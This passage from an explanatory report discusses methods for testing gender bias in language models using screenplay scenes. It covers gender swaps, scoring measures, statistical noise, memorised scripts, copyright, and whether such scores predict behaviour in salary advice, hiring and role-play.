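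Smith and Williams also counted which occupations came up in the conversations. For each occupation, they compared the share of mentions that followed a woman's name with women's share of that job in the US workforce. The correlation was 0.58 for the BlenderBot model with 2.7 billion parameters, 0.20 for the one with 400 million and 0.02 for the one with 90 million. The count includes any mention of a job, so it does not show that the speaker with the woman's name held it.

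Another measure used a program that guesses gender from the wording of a turn. It would be right half the time if the conversations contained no clues to gender. On the largest BlenderBot, it was right 51.4% of the time when the first speaker gave a name and 52.9% when they used a gendered noun such as "woman". A name therefore seems to be a weaker signal than an explicit statement of gender.

The effect was also strongest just after the introduction and faded as the conversation went on. A screenplay may counteract this fading, since it repeats the character's name above every speech.

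Like the Twitter chatbots in *Does Gender Matter?*, these models are too small for their scores to say much about current assistants.

### Writing the versions

The researcher first decides where to stop the scene. If the hospital scene stops after Dr. Hale says "They fetch", the model writes the nurse's answer, and the researcher can see how readily the nurse gives way. If it stops after the nurse asks "Then what do I fetch?", the model writes Hale's answer, and the researcher can check whether the surgeon accepts the nurse's diagnosis, as she does in the script.

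If the researcher stops after "They fetch", only the word "her" in the action lines shows that Hale is a woman, and only the name Tom suggests that the nurse is a man. Changing one, both or neither of these words gives four versions. The results in the last column are invented.

| Surgeon | Nurse | Action line | Replies in which the nurse gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Man | "TOM, 30s, a nurse, runs up to her." | 40% |
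| Woman | Woman | "TINA, 30s, a nurse, runs up to her." | 50% |
| Man | Man | "TOM, 30s, a nurse, runs up to him." | 45% |
| Man | Woman | "TINA, 30s, a nurse, runs up to him." | 65% |

The researcher must also change the name above the nurse's speech and in the instruction, such as "Write only TINA's next line." In this example, changing Tom to Tina makes the nurse give way more often, by 10 percentage points if Hale is a woman and 20 if Hale is a man. A researcher who kept Hale female would find only the smaller difference.

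Some differences between the versions could be reasonable, because Tina may object to a male surgeon's insult as sexist. Before reading any replies, the researcher should decide which differences count as bias.

A model can easily overlook "her", and a name only hints at gender, so the researcher could also write versions that state each character's gender, as in "a woman in her 50s". If the gap appears only in those versions, the model probably missed the weaker clues.

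Other scenes need more changes. *Queens are Powerful too* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2019) uses LIGHT, a collection of conversations between fantasy characters that online workers invented. Of its 1,877 characters, 258 were male, 159 were female and the rest had no stated gender. Male words made up 73.4% of the gendered words in the dialogue, compared with 50.1% in ConvAI2, a collection of ordinary chat.

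To balance LIGHT, Dinan and colleagues had people rewrite each character description for the other gender, because automatic word swaps can produce ungrammatical sentences. The rewriters also changed the relatives, so a woman described in relation to her father became a man described in relation to his mother. This makes the description fit the new gender but changes two people at once, so a researcher using it in a bias test could not tell which change had affected the model's reply.

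*Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) takes a stricter approach to swapping the people in personal stories posted online. It instructs a language model to leave bystanders unchanged. If a man's daughter becomes his son, for example, his fiancée remains a woman. Other details change only where the swap would make them impossible. When a man with a pregnant wife becomes a woman with a husband, she has to be the one who is pregnant. The model must reject any swap that would make the story contradictory or remove a conflict that makes sense only for one gender.

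Film scenes need the same checks. A scene about a woman joining an all-male fire crew loses its point if the researcher changes her to a man, so the researcher should leave it out. The researcher should also report how many scenes were left out, because they may be the ones in which gender matters most.

A job swap is harder to interpret. Tom could become a junior doctor, with Hale's line changed to "Junior doctors don't think." But a junior doctor has different duties and more say in a diagnosis, so a bolder reply could reflect those differences rather than bias against nurses. Comparing women and men within each job avoids this problem. With two jobs for Tom's character and two genders for each character, the scene has eight versions.

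### Checking that the model follows the swap

A model may ignore the change in a character's gender that the test relies on. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes stories that a model continued from the words "the nurse and his partner". Most treated the nurse as a man, as "his" implies, but some made the nurse a woman. One of these introduces a man called Marcus and mentions "her 6 AM shift" and "her uniforms". If a model does this in the hospital scene, the researcher is comparing two female nurses and may find no difference.

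Translating into a language with gendered adjectives makes mistakes about gender easy to count. For *WMT24 Test Suite*, Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2024) wrote short, novel-style passages in which characters such as a "pretty nurse" and a "strong doctor" describe themselves or each other. Spanish adjectives often have to match the gender of the person described, so a Spanish translation shows which gender the system assumed.

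GPT-4's translations used the correct gendered form in 99.0% of cases when a character's pronouns matched the stereotype, but in only 52.7% when they went against it. These figures exclude translations that avoided gendered forms. GPT-4 was among the most affected systems, and about half of those tested handled pronouns that went against the stereotype well. GPT-4 is now old, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but a researcher can easily check by asking the model at the end of each scene whether the nurse is a woman or a man.

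Dawkins and colleagues also found that some systems tended to assume that two speakers were of opposite genders, while others tended to give them the same gender. If the nurse had a gender-neutral name such as Alex, changing Hale from a woman to a man could therefore also change the nurse's gender in the model's reply.

The manner of speaking mattered too. One system used masculine Czech adjectives 88% of the time when a speaker of unknown gender said something in a stereotypically masculine way, such as "suavely", and 45% of the time when the adverb was stereotypically feminine, such as "gently". Parentheticals in a screenplay also describe how a line is spoken, so they should stay the same in every version of a scene.

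### Scoring the replies

A single score can miss the way a reply differs, so the researcher needs several measures. The replies in this table are invented.

| Measure | What it records | A nurse's reply that would score high |
|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | Unhappy or angry wording | "I hate every shift I work with you." |
| Offence | Insults and slurs | "Get them yourself, you old fraud." |
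| Career words | Words about jobs and promotion | "I'm applying to medical school." |
| Family words | Words about relatives and home | "My kids get more respect from their teacher." |
| Deference | Apologies, or obedience without objection | "Sorry, Doctor. What do you need?" |
| Assumed role | A job, gender or relationship the scene does not state | "You didn't talk to me like that at our wedding." |

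Sentiment is difficult to interpret. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) examines stories written by models that can also process images, and finds that most of the models gave female characters more positive sentences. The study treats this difference as a stereotype too, because it portrays women as more emotionally positive. If Tina's replies to an insult are more cheerful than Tom's, the model may be reproducing a stereotype that women stay pleasant when insulted, rather than treating her better.

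Career words will be common in any hospital scene, so only the difference between versions is informative. A scoring program may also rate gendered words differently, for example "she" as more positive than "he". The researcher can prevent this by replacing names and pronouns with neutral labels before scoring.

Deference is closest to what the hospital scene is about, and measuring it probably requires human judges or a language model with precise instructions. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) shows why it is worth measuring. Female patients asked for reassurance more often than male patients in the artificial consultations it examines, but in a set of real Indian consultations, gender differences were small or reversed. The differences in the artificial American consultations were mostly within three to four percentage points, so a test with only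 a few hundred replies could miss them.

Researchers who use a language model to score replies need to check it against human judgements on each measure. Kazemi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to identify the gender of main characters, and it matched two human annotators in 97% of the cases where both annotators had named the same gender. Recognising deference is harder, since "Yes, Doctor" can be obedient or sarcastic.

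The assumed role can include the relationship between two speakers. In *Subversive Characters and Stereotyping Readers*, Chang, Ho and Bamman (2024) built a program that guesses from a television scene whether two characters are colleagues, siblings, spouses or something else. They collected scripts for the first episodes of 787 series and took the true relationships from Wikipedia.

Chang and colleagues were most interested in the program's mistakes. In *Gilmore Girls*, for example, Rory tells her mother, "Lorelai, go to your room!" A reader who knows only how parents and children usually talk would guess that Rory is the parent. In *The Big Bang Theory*, Howard and Raj are colleagues, and the program labelled their scenes as conversations between colleagues 70.2% of the time in the first season but only 46.4% in the eighth. It labelled a small share of the later scenes as conversations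 between spouses.

These guesses are rough. The best program named the true relationship in 36.7% of cases, compared with 26.5% for always answering "colleague". A researcher could also use the question in a swap test, by asking a chat model how Hale and the nurse know each other outside work. If the model suggests a romance more often for Tina and a male Hale than for Tom and a female Hale, it is probably relying on a stereotype about surgeons and nurses.

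### Separating gender from noise

Chat models usually vary their answers, so the same scene can produce an apology one time and an insult the next. With 20 replies to each of two versions of a scene, the difference between two percentages near 50% has a margin of error of about 31 points. The margin falls to about 10 points with 200 replies per version and about 4 with 1,000. A researcher can learn about one scene from many replies, or about scenes in general from a few replies to each of many scenes.

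Repeating the same scene measures this random variation but not the effect of changing a word. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical exam questions to the model DeepSeek-R1 and changed the patient's gender. The model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases, compared with 14.1% when they reworded one sentence without changing its meaning. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% rate alone was no evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

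Yang and colleagues recommend comparing each swap with a paraphrase that changes about the same amount of text. Replacing "her" with "him" in the hospital scene changes one word, so a suitable control would also change one, for example "chart" to "form". When they added such controls to an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests of sensitivity to patient details or writing style were significant.

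The method can still find bias. Yang and colleagues also had models infer people's occupations from short biographies, and changing the person's gender caused a small but clear shift in the answers, in a consistent direction.

The direction of changed answers matters because changes can cancel out. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models judge how urgently emergency patients needed care. When the patient's gender was swapped, Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating in 43.8% of cases, more than any other model, but it rated women as less urgent about as often as men. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the female version as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the male one. Counting only changed answers would make Nemotron-3-Super look the most biased, even though DeepSeek-V3.1's changes disadvantaged women more often than men.

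Names are another source of noise because they suggest age, class and ethnicity as well as gender. Young and Matthews chose replacement names associated with the same race as the original patient. They also tested two models by changing only the stated gender. Gemini 3 Flash showed no tendency to underrate women in this test, but it did when the name changed too. DeepSeek-V3.1 underrated them in both cases. The two models therefore reacted to different clues, which a test that always changed both would not have shown.

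A researcher can measure the effect of names by comparing them within a gender as well as across genders. Suppose the model answers the hospital scene 1,000 times with each of four names, always with a female surgeon, and the nurse gives way this often:

| Name | Replies in which the nurse gives way |
|---|---|
| Tom | 40% |
| Mark | 50% |
| Tina | 50% |
| Anna | 60% |

The average is 45% for the men and 55% for the women, a difference of 10 points. But Tom and Mark also differ by 10 points, and so do Tina and Anna. A researcher who compared only Tom with Anna would report a gap of 20 points, and one who compared only Mark with Tina would report none.

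SEAT's permutation test gives a p of 0.33 here, because two of the six ways to divide the names produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. More replies for these names would not help, but four names for each gender would allow 70 divisions, so p could be as low as 0.014.

### Combining scenes and films

For each scene s, the researcher calculates a paired difference

D_s = mean score with a female nurse − mean score with a male nurse

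and then averages D_s over all the scenes.

The average should stay in its original units, such as percentage points. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the paired differences has the same drawback as SEAT's effect size. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) points out that this gives a small but uniform shift a very large score. In its swap tests with 100 simulated survey respondents, random variation between runs alone produced a standardised score of about 0.09.

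Scenes from the same film are not independent, so the margin of error has to grow by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of scenes per film and ρ is the share of the variation in D_s that comes from differences between films. Suppose a study uses ten scenes from each of 40 films and finds an average difference of 5 points, with a margin of 4 points if all 400 scenes were independent. If ρ is 0.25, the factor is 1.8 and the margin becomes about 7 points. The true difference could then be anywhere from −2 to 12 points, so the result no longer shows that the model treats female nurses differently.

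Resampling by film gives a suitable margin without an estimate of ρ. A program draws 40 films at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, so some films appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every scene from each film it draws, calculates the average difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages forms the confidence interval. Chi and colleagues recommend a related solution, a statistical model that estimates a separate effect for each film.

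Careful analysis cannot correct a biased choice of scenes. If the researcher searches for scenes in which surgeons insult nurses, the result shows how the model continues such scenes, not how it treats nurses in general. Errors in the original gender labels matter less here than when counting characters by gender, because the researcher sets the gender in every version.

### Famous scenes and memorised dialogue

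The hospital scene is invented, but a chat model was probably trained on many real scripts. OpenSubtitles, for example, is part of the Pile, a large public collection of training text that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020. Companies rarely publish a full list of their current models' training data, so a researcher usually cannot confirm that a particular film is absent.

Memorised dialogue can create a false difference between genders. Suppose a scene from a real film has a male surgeon and a female nurse, and the nurse's next line is an apology. A model recites that line in 30% of its replies to the original scene, but never when the nurse is male. In all other replies, the nurse apologises 40% of the time regardless of gender. The measured rates will be 58% for the woman and 40% for the man, an 18-point gap caused entirely by the model's memory of one film.

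Recitation can also hide a real difference. If the model recites the scripted line in 30% of its replies to each version of the scene, only the other 70% can differ, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7.

Removing the speakers' names is not enough to disguise a scene. For the *TVSHOWGUESS* collection, Sang and colleagues replaced the main characters' names with codes such as P0 and P1 and asked who was speaking. In a scene from *Friends*, one speaker thanks Joey for a cup of coffee, and another recalls going through the same thing "with Ben and Carol". A viewer knows the second speaker is Ross, because Ben is his son and Carol his former wife.

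Sang and colleagues analysed 105 scenes from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. In more than 60% of cases, identifying a speaker required knowledge of what the characters had been through. Their programs received the earlier scenes, so the scores do not measure memorisation. If a researcher withheld those scenes, a chat model that still identified Ross as the speaker would probably be using what it had learned about the series in training.

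Chang and colleagues' results are consistent with such recognition. Meta's Llama 3 70B correctly identified the relationship between two characters in 24.3% of cases with the original names and 19.7% when codes replaced the names. For OpenAI's o1-mini, accuracy fell from 24.1% to 18.1%.

These drops do not prove that the models had memorised the scenes, because names also reveal gender and a shared surname suggests a family. The best program that Chang and colleagues trained themselves also fell slightly without names, from 36.7% to 33.8%. Always answering "colleague" would score 26.5%, and both chat models scored below that, so if they recognised the series, it did not help them much.

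A researcher can test for memorisation by giving the model the unaltered opening of a scene several times and comparing its replies with the real next line. A reply that matches several consecutive words of the script, especially unusual ones, suggests recitation. Matching a short line such as "I love you" is no evidence, because a model could easily produce it without having seen the script. The researcher can also ask the model to name the film, but it could have learned the title and plot from reviews without memorising the dialogue.

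Several changes can reduce the problem:

| Change | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| New names for people and places in every version | Recognition by name | Famous lines and plots |
| Paraphrased dialogue | Word-for-word recitation | Recognition of the plot |
| Scripts written after the model's training | Almost all memorisation | Drafts that leaked earlier, and sequels with familiar characters |
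| Unreleased scripts | Almost all memorisation | A small and unusual sample |

Renaming works best if every version gets new names. If the female version keeps the original names and only the male version gets new ones, the model can recognise the female version more easily.

Paraphrasing replaces the screenwriter's wording and can change its meaning. For example, a paraphraser might soften "Nurses don't think" to "Nurses shouldn't make diagnoses". If a language model does the paraphrasing, it may also add stereotypes. The researcher should paraphrase the scene once and make all the gender versions from that text.

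Unreleased scripts are the least likely to be in a model's training data, but researchers need permission to use them. Writers whose scripts never became films may also differ from those whose scripts did. Depending on its terms of service, a company may store the scripts researchers send to its model and use them to train the next one.

A practical compromise is to use famous, obscure and new scripts and report the results for each group separately. If the gap between female and male nurses is similar in all three groups, memorisation is unlikely to explain it. If it appears only in the famous scripts, the model may be repeating their plots.

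### Sharing a test made from copyrighted scripts

Studios or writers own the copyright in most screenplays, and posting a script online for reading does not give researchers the right to republish it. The law often allows more copying for analysis than for publication. In the European Union, for example, research organisations can copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, but this does not allow them to publish the copies online. In the United States, sharing excerpts may count as fair use, depending on their length, the purpose of sharing them and the effect on the market for the work.

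A scene test needs more text than a set of sentence pairs. One line from a film is a short quotation, but hundreds of scenes, each in several versions, could reproduce a large part of some scripts. Changing a character's gender does not remove the copyright, since most of the words are still the screenwriter's.

Researchers can instead publish the film titles, the position of each scene and a program that makes the versions from the reader's own copy of the script. Others can then repeat the study only if they find the same draft. Scripts disappear from websites, and a shooting script may differ from an earlier draft. A digital fingerprint computed from each file's contents would let readers confirm that they have the same file without revealing the text.

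Films released before 1931 avoid the legal problem in the United States because their copyright has expired, but many are silent, and their stereotypes are nearly a century old. A researcher could also commission new scenes and buy the right to publish them, although screenwriters who know the purpose may insert stereotypes deliberately.

Publishing a test makes it easier for future models to learn it. Researchers can release some of the scenes so that others can inspect their quality, and keep the rest private for testing new models. Other researchers then have to trust the owners of the private scenes, or send them a model to test.

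## Whether the scores predict behaviour in use

For most people, a bias score from film dialogue matters only if it helps predict how a model will treat them or what it will write for them. Nobody seems to have checked whether any film-based test does this. The closest evidence comes from other short tests of gender and occupational bias, whose scores poorly predict how models behave in longer, more realistic tasks.

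### Short tests and realistic tasks

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard test with three tasks that people might give a chat model. The standard test gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "nurse is", and records the probability the model gives to each of 11 male words, such as "he" and "boy", and 11 female words as the next word. The study used 40 jobs, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men.

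In the realistic tasks, the models wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a given job, a profile of an imaginary customer for product designers, and a short paragraph for someone learning English. Each model wrote at least 30 texts for each job in each task. A text counted as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male.

Lum and colleagues scored both kinds of test in three ways:

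neutrality = average of |m − f|

skew = average of (m − f)

stereotype = average of (s − a)

For each job, m and f are the male and female shares, s is the share that matches the gender of most real workers in the job, and a is the share that does not. The averages are taken over all jobs. Three invented models show how the measures differ:

| Model | Male surgeons | Male nurses | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
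|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | 0% | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Model A writes equal numbers of women and men but mostly gives each job to the expected gender. Model C makes almost all its characters men and still gets a perfect stereotype score.

The study covered nine models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral. The researchers could not get word probabilities for GPT-4 and Mixtral, so they ran the standard test on only the other seven. The table shows how closely the ranking of those seven on the standard test matched their ranking on each realistic task. A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

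| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Customer profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The standard test hardly predicted results on the realistic tasks, with an average correlation of 0.12. A developer who used it to pick the least biased of the three Llama 2 models would have been right in three of the nine comparisons, as expected from guessing. The realistic tasks hardly predicted each other either, with average correlations of 0.04 to 0.18.

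Seven models are too few to show that the tests are unrelated. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. In the skew comparison, Lum and colleagues also treated the most negative score as the least biased, so a model that wrote only about women would rank as the least biased of all. They conclude, with suitable caution, that there is not yet evidence that standard tests are reliable stand-ins for bias in real use.

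In *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) changed a model's score and checked whether its behaviour followed, which avoided the need for many models. They trained three speech-understanding models to choose stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or neutral answers to multiple-choice questions. The models became nearly perfect on the test they were trained for, but the training carried over only partly to a second multiple-choice test.

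The effect of training models to choose anti-stereotyped answers carried over even less reliably to longer answers. The researchers played the models recordings of women's and men's voices asking for career advice, emotional support, a promotion or a story. The trained models changed a little in the intended direction on some measures, such as the status of the jobs they suggested, but moved the wrong way on others. Each task used only ten female and ten male voices, so small improvements could have gone unnoticed.

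The wording of a test can also change its result. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that drawing attention to gender, or phrasing the task as an instruction, significantly shifted which pronouns models used. It also found that measures based on generated text often showed more bias than measures based on word probabilities. Two tests can therefore give different results for the same model even when both use the same jobs.

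CineBias, the set of sentence pairs from film subtitles, has had no comparable check. Its author compared it with CrowS-Pairs, another short test. Chi and colleagues compared film characters with real survey respondents, but describe this as a way to measure films rather than a test of validity.

To check whether the scores predict behaviour in use, researchers could run a film-based test and a realistic task on the same models and correlate the scores. With 20 models, a correlation of about 0.45 would be statistically significant. Scenes might predict behaviour better than sentence pairs because the model has to write a reply, though Lum and colleagues' realistic tasks also required writing, and scores on one barely predicted scores on another.

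### More women, but the same order of jobs

Studies of free writing show what models do when nobody has specified a character's gender. For *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write the opening of a story about a person in a given job. Each model wrote 75 openings for each of 106 jobs. A program guessed the main character's gender from the name and was right in 98.8% of the 3,000 cases the researchers checked.

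Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of characters, depending on the model. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 jobs, and men did so in only five. Even jobs that people regard as neutral or slightly male, such as lawyer, often went to women.

The researchers then ranked the jobs from most male to most female. They compared each model's ranking with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems, and with the US workforce. They measured agreement using Kendall's tau, which is the share of job pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For GPT-4o, tau was 0.57 with the ratings and 0.54 with the workforce. A tau of 0.57 means that about 78% of pairs were in the same order, ignoring ties.

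A model can write mostly female characters and still follow stereotypes, because the overall share of women doesn't determine how they are distributed across jobs. Suppose a model makes 10% of surgeons and 80% of nurses women, and further training multiplies the odds of a woman by nine in every job. Women then make up 50% of surgeons and 97% of nurses. Their average share across the two jobs has risen from 45% to about 74%, but nurses are still much more likely than surgeons to be women.

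Chen and colleagues suggest that developers' later training caused the surplus of women. They point to GPT-2 XL, which had no such training and made 82% of its main characters men. GPT-2 XL is also much older and smaller, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. The study described earlier, which compared one model's training stages, gives better evidence. In that study, the odds of a female character rose at every stage.

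Their other conclusion, that models follow stereotypes more closely than they follow the actual workforce, is less certain. All ten models matched the stereotype ratings better, but the differences in tau were only 0.03 to 0.12, and the researchers do not test whether chance could explain them.

A model could also make Dr. Hale a woman every time and still describe her in stereotyped terms, for example mainly as kind. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had GPT models choose ten words to describe women and men in the same occupation. The models generally described women with more words about caring and men with more words about outstanding ability. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites an earlier study that found a similar pattern in GPT-3 stories, where descriptions of female characters focused on appearance and male characters had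 more power.

### Differences between languages and models

Models sometimes write fewer women, as Kazemi and colleagues found when they asked eight models for material such as film scenes, podcasts and short videos. The prompts covered 12 occupations and 10 domestic activities, in English, Hindi, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. For comparison, 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States said who usually does each job or activity in their country.

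When asked the same question directly, the five general-purpose models matched the survey well, with an average correlation of 0.81. When they wrote media instead, their characters shifted towards men by 0.72 points on a scale from −2 (male) to +2 (female). Cooks changed the most, from 16% male in direct answers to 79% male in the generated media.

The size of the shift depended heavily on the language of the prompt. For India and Nigeria, the shift was four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba than in English, where it was small and not statistically significant. For Kenya, it was roughly twice as large in Swahili as in English. There was no shift in Hausa. A test that used only English-language films would probably miss most of this effect.

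Some of the difference between direct answers and media may come from the format. A direct answer can describe a job as split equally between women and men, but a story about one cook usually has to make the cook a woman or a man. A model that always chose the more common gender in each job would exaggerate small differences. But this would push some jobs towards women and others towards men, so it does not easily explain a general shift towards men.

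Kazemi and colleagues attribute the conflict with Chen and colleagues' results partly to the countries, languages and roles in their prompts, and partly to different ways of identifying gender. The choice of models may matter too. *StereoTales* (2026), by Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, reports that 60% of GPT-5.4's main characters were women, while 60% of GPT-5 Mini's were men, although OpenAI made both models.

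*StereoTales* covers 23 models and more than 650,000 stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as a gender, income or line of work, and a situation such as looking for a job. The researchers looked for other characteristics that appeared alongside that fact at least twice as often as expected. A group of 247 people in Britain rated 784 of these links, of which 118 counted as harmful.

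All 23 models linked non-binary characters with creative work, giving them such jobs 2.9 times as often as expected. Only six models linked women with office support jobs strongly enough to meet the threshold of twice the expected share. However, that threshold is hard to meet when many characters are women. If women make up 60% of a model's characters, even a job held only by women has just 1.67 times the expected share. In a separate analysis by language, which included weaker links, office support jobs went disproportionately to women and jobs in business, finance and law to men in all ten languages.

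Le Jeune and colleagues also had the models rate the links for harm. Every model rated some of its own links as harmful. This adds to the evidence that a model's ability to recognise stereotypes does not stop it from writing them.

In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) tested ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. They asked each model to imagine who wrote a childish sentence about, for example, a doll or an action figure, and to give the writer's name, age and gender rather than produce a full story. They ran each of 40 sentences ten times.

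Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 gave masculine sentences to girls more often than they gave feminine sentences to boys. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did the reverse. The other five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, showed no significant difference. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was no longer significant without the six control sentences that stated the writer's gender.

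A model can show no difference between girls and boys and still stereotype both. GPT-5.5 gave the expected gender about 90% of the time for both kinds of sentence.

### What women and men talk about

Ding and colleagues based another experiment on the Bechdel test of what women in films talk about. They gave GPT-4 prompts such as "Write two lines of dialogue between a woman and a man" and had volunteers label the topics. The table shows the English results for 100 dialogues per pair, with the first speaker listed first.

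| Topic | Woman to woman | Woman to man | Man to woman | Man to man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General talk and greetings | 30% | 34% | 64% | 16% |
| Careers and personal development | 42% | 6% | 10% | 56% |
| Hobbies and activities | 16% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Complaints and conflicts | 0% | 38% | 6% | 6% |
| Family and housework | 4% | 20% | 2% | 6% |
| Affection and goodwill | 0% | 2% | 18% | 0% |
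| Appearance | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Men discussed careers with each other more often than women did. The gap in English was 14 percentage points, only slightly larger than chance could explain, but it was in the same direction in all six languages tested. Women discussed appearance with each other in 8% of English dialogues and 46% of Chinese ones.

The larger difference is between same-gender and mixed pairs. Two women often discussed work, but when a woman spoke first to a man, 58% of the dialogues were about complaints, family or housework. The Bechdel test covers only conversations between women, so it would not detect this difference.

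This is another reason to test all four gender combinations in a scripted scene, since changing Tom to Tina while Hale remains a woman also changes the pair from a man and a woman to two women.

GPT-4 is now old, and two lines with no setting tend to produce stock situations. But the labels seem fairly reliable. An earlier version of the study, *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2024), used language models to label the topics, and its English figures for careers differed from the later human labels by only one or two percentage points.

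### Scripts compared with other test material

Researchers can also test models with templates such as "nurse is", sentences that online workers write, or messages that people have sent to a chatbot. These sources have different weaknesses.

| Source | Realism | Control | Cost | Privacy | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | Long exchanges, written as drama | Moderate, since swaps need checking | Cheap to collect, expensive to label | Few concerns, but copyright applies | High for famous films |
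| Templates | Low | High | Very low | No concerns | High once published, but easy to replace |
| Crowd-written items | Low to moderate | Moderate, with many faulty items | Payment for writing and checking | Few concerns | High once published |
| Chat logs | High | Low | High outside AI companies | Serious concerns | Low if private |

Templates help show which word causes a difference, because everything else stays the same. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* considers them best suited to models that do not generate text, and notes that multiple-choice questions cannot capture the complexity of real requests either. Crowd-written sentences are more varied, but reviewers have found many faults in the best-known sets.

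Chat logs are the best evidence of how often bias affects users. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) replayed real requests to ChatGPT under different user names. They used a language model to judge whether a pair of replies reinforced a harmful gender stereotype, and its ratings closely matched human ones. They found harmful stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs after allowing for random variation.

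The rate was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story. It exceeded 2% for story requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but stayed below 1% on every task for the newer models. Even those models are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The difference between tasks still suggests that a test based on fiction covers the kind of task where gender stereotypes are most likely to appear, so its score would tend to overstate how often they appear in chatbot use as a whole.

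Eloundou and colleagues could replay only the first message of a conversation from their chat logs, because a different reply might have led the user to write something else next. A scripted scene avoids this limitation because the researcher can fix several turns and change only the gender, although the lines may not be what a real person would have said.

Other researchers cannot repeat the study on the same conversations, because OpenAI keeps them private. They can use public collections such as WildChat and LMSYS, but a model may have been trained on those. Researchers could sensibly use chat logs to find out which tasks matter, and then use templates or scripts to study those tasks under closer control.

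### Uses that suit scripts

Scripts are well suited to auditing training data. A developer planning to train a model on screenplays can count how many surgeons are women, or how often characters insult nurses, without assuming that the dialogue resembles ordinary conversation. Chi and colleagues argue that researchers should compare such a collection with the real world before asking whether a model exaggerates the collection's patterns. But the audit covers only the training data, and later training can reduce or reverse what the model learned from it.

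Scripts also suit tests of software for screenwriters, because the software is meant to continue scenes. A company could take a hospital scene with a nurse and a surgeon, remove every clue to the nurse's gender, and have its model write the next page. It could then count how often the model makes the nurse a woman and how often the surgeon listens. It should do this in each language it sells the software in.

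The company could use the same scenes to test whether an instruction fixes the problem. When Kazemi and colleagues told models to include balanced representation, most wrote too many women. For GPT-5.1, the correlation with the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22. Asking for realistic demographics avoided this excess but did not reliably improve the match.

Scripts are also good for testing role-play, because people ask chat models to play characters in games and interactive stories, and a script supplies a character, a situation and several turns of dialogue. The researcher should measure only what the instructions leave open. If a user asks for a surgeon who despises nurses, Hale's insult follows the instructions. If the instructions don't describe the nurse's temperament, but Tina apologises more often than Tom, the difference comes from the model.

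A test should resemble the way the product is used. A model that writes a whole scene controls both characters, but in role-play a person writes one of them and may steer the conversation away from a stereotype.

### Career advice and hiring

Scripts are a poor test of how a model advises real people. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models for help with salary negotiations. The candidates had the same qualifications and differed only in first name and pronouns. They made 80,000 such requests, after an earlier round of 6,000 in which the candidates stated their gender.

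All four models recommended higher salary targets for men than for women. The average gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. When the models ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate, they ranked parental leave and remote work higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men, although no candidate had mentioned a family.

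A film scene would probably not reveal this bias. Few scripts include a request for a salary target, and a model that writes bold lines for a female surgeon might still advise a woman to ask for less money. Testing salary advice directly is also easier. Born and colleagues needed no character labels or judgements about satire, and they reported their main result in dollars.

Their findings also show why a low average rate of bias is not enough. Harmful stereotypes could be rare across all of a chatbot's responses but still common in its salary advice, which is a small part of its use.

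Hiring needs its own test too, because the harm depends on whom a system selects. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used ChatGPT as a hiring manager and found differences in its recommendations by gender. The study notes that New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. For such an audit, a hospital that screens applicants with a chat model would need to compare the model's ratings of equally qualified women and men for the hospital's vacancies. The model's continuation of a scene about a surgeon and a nurse would not show whether those ratings differ.
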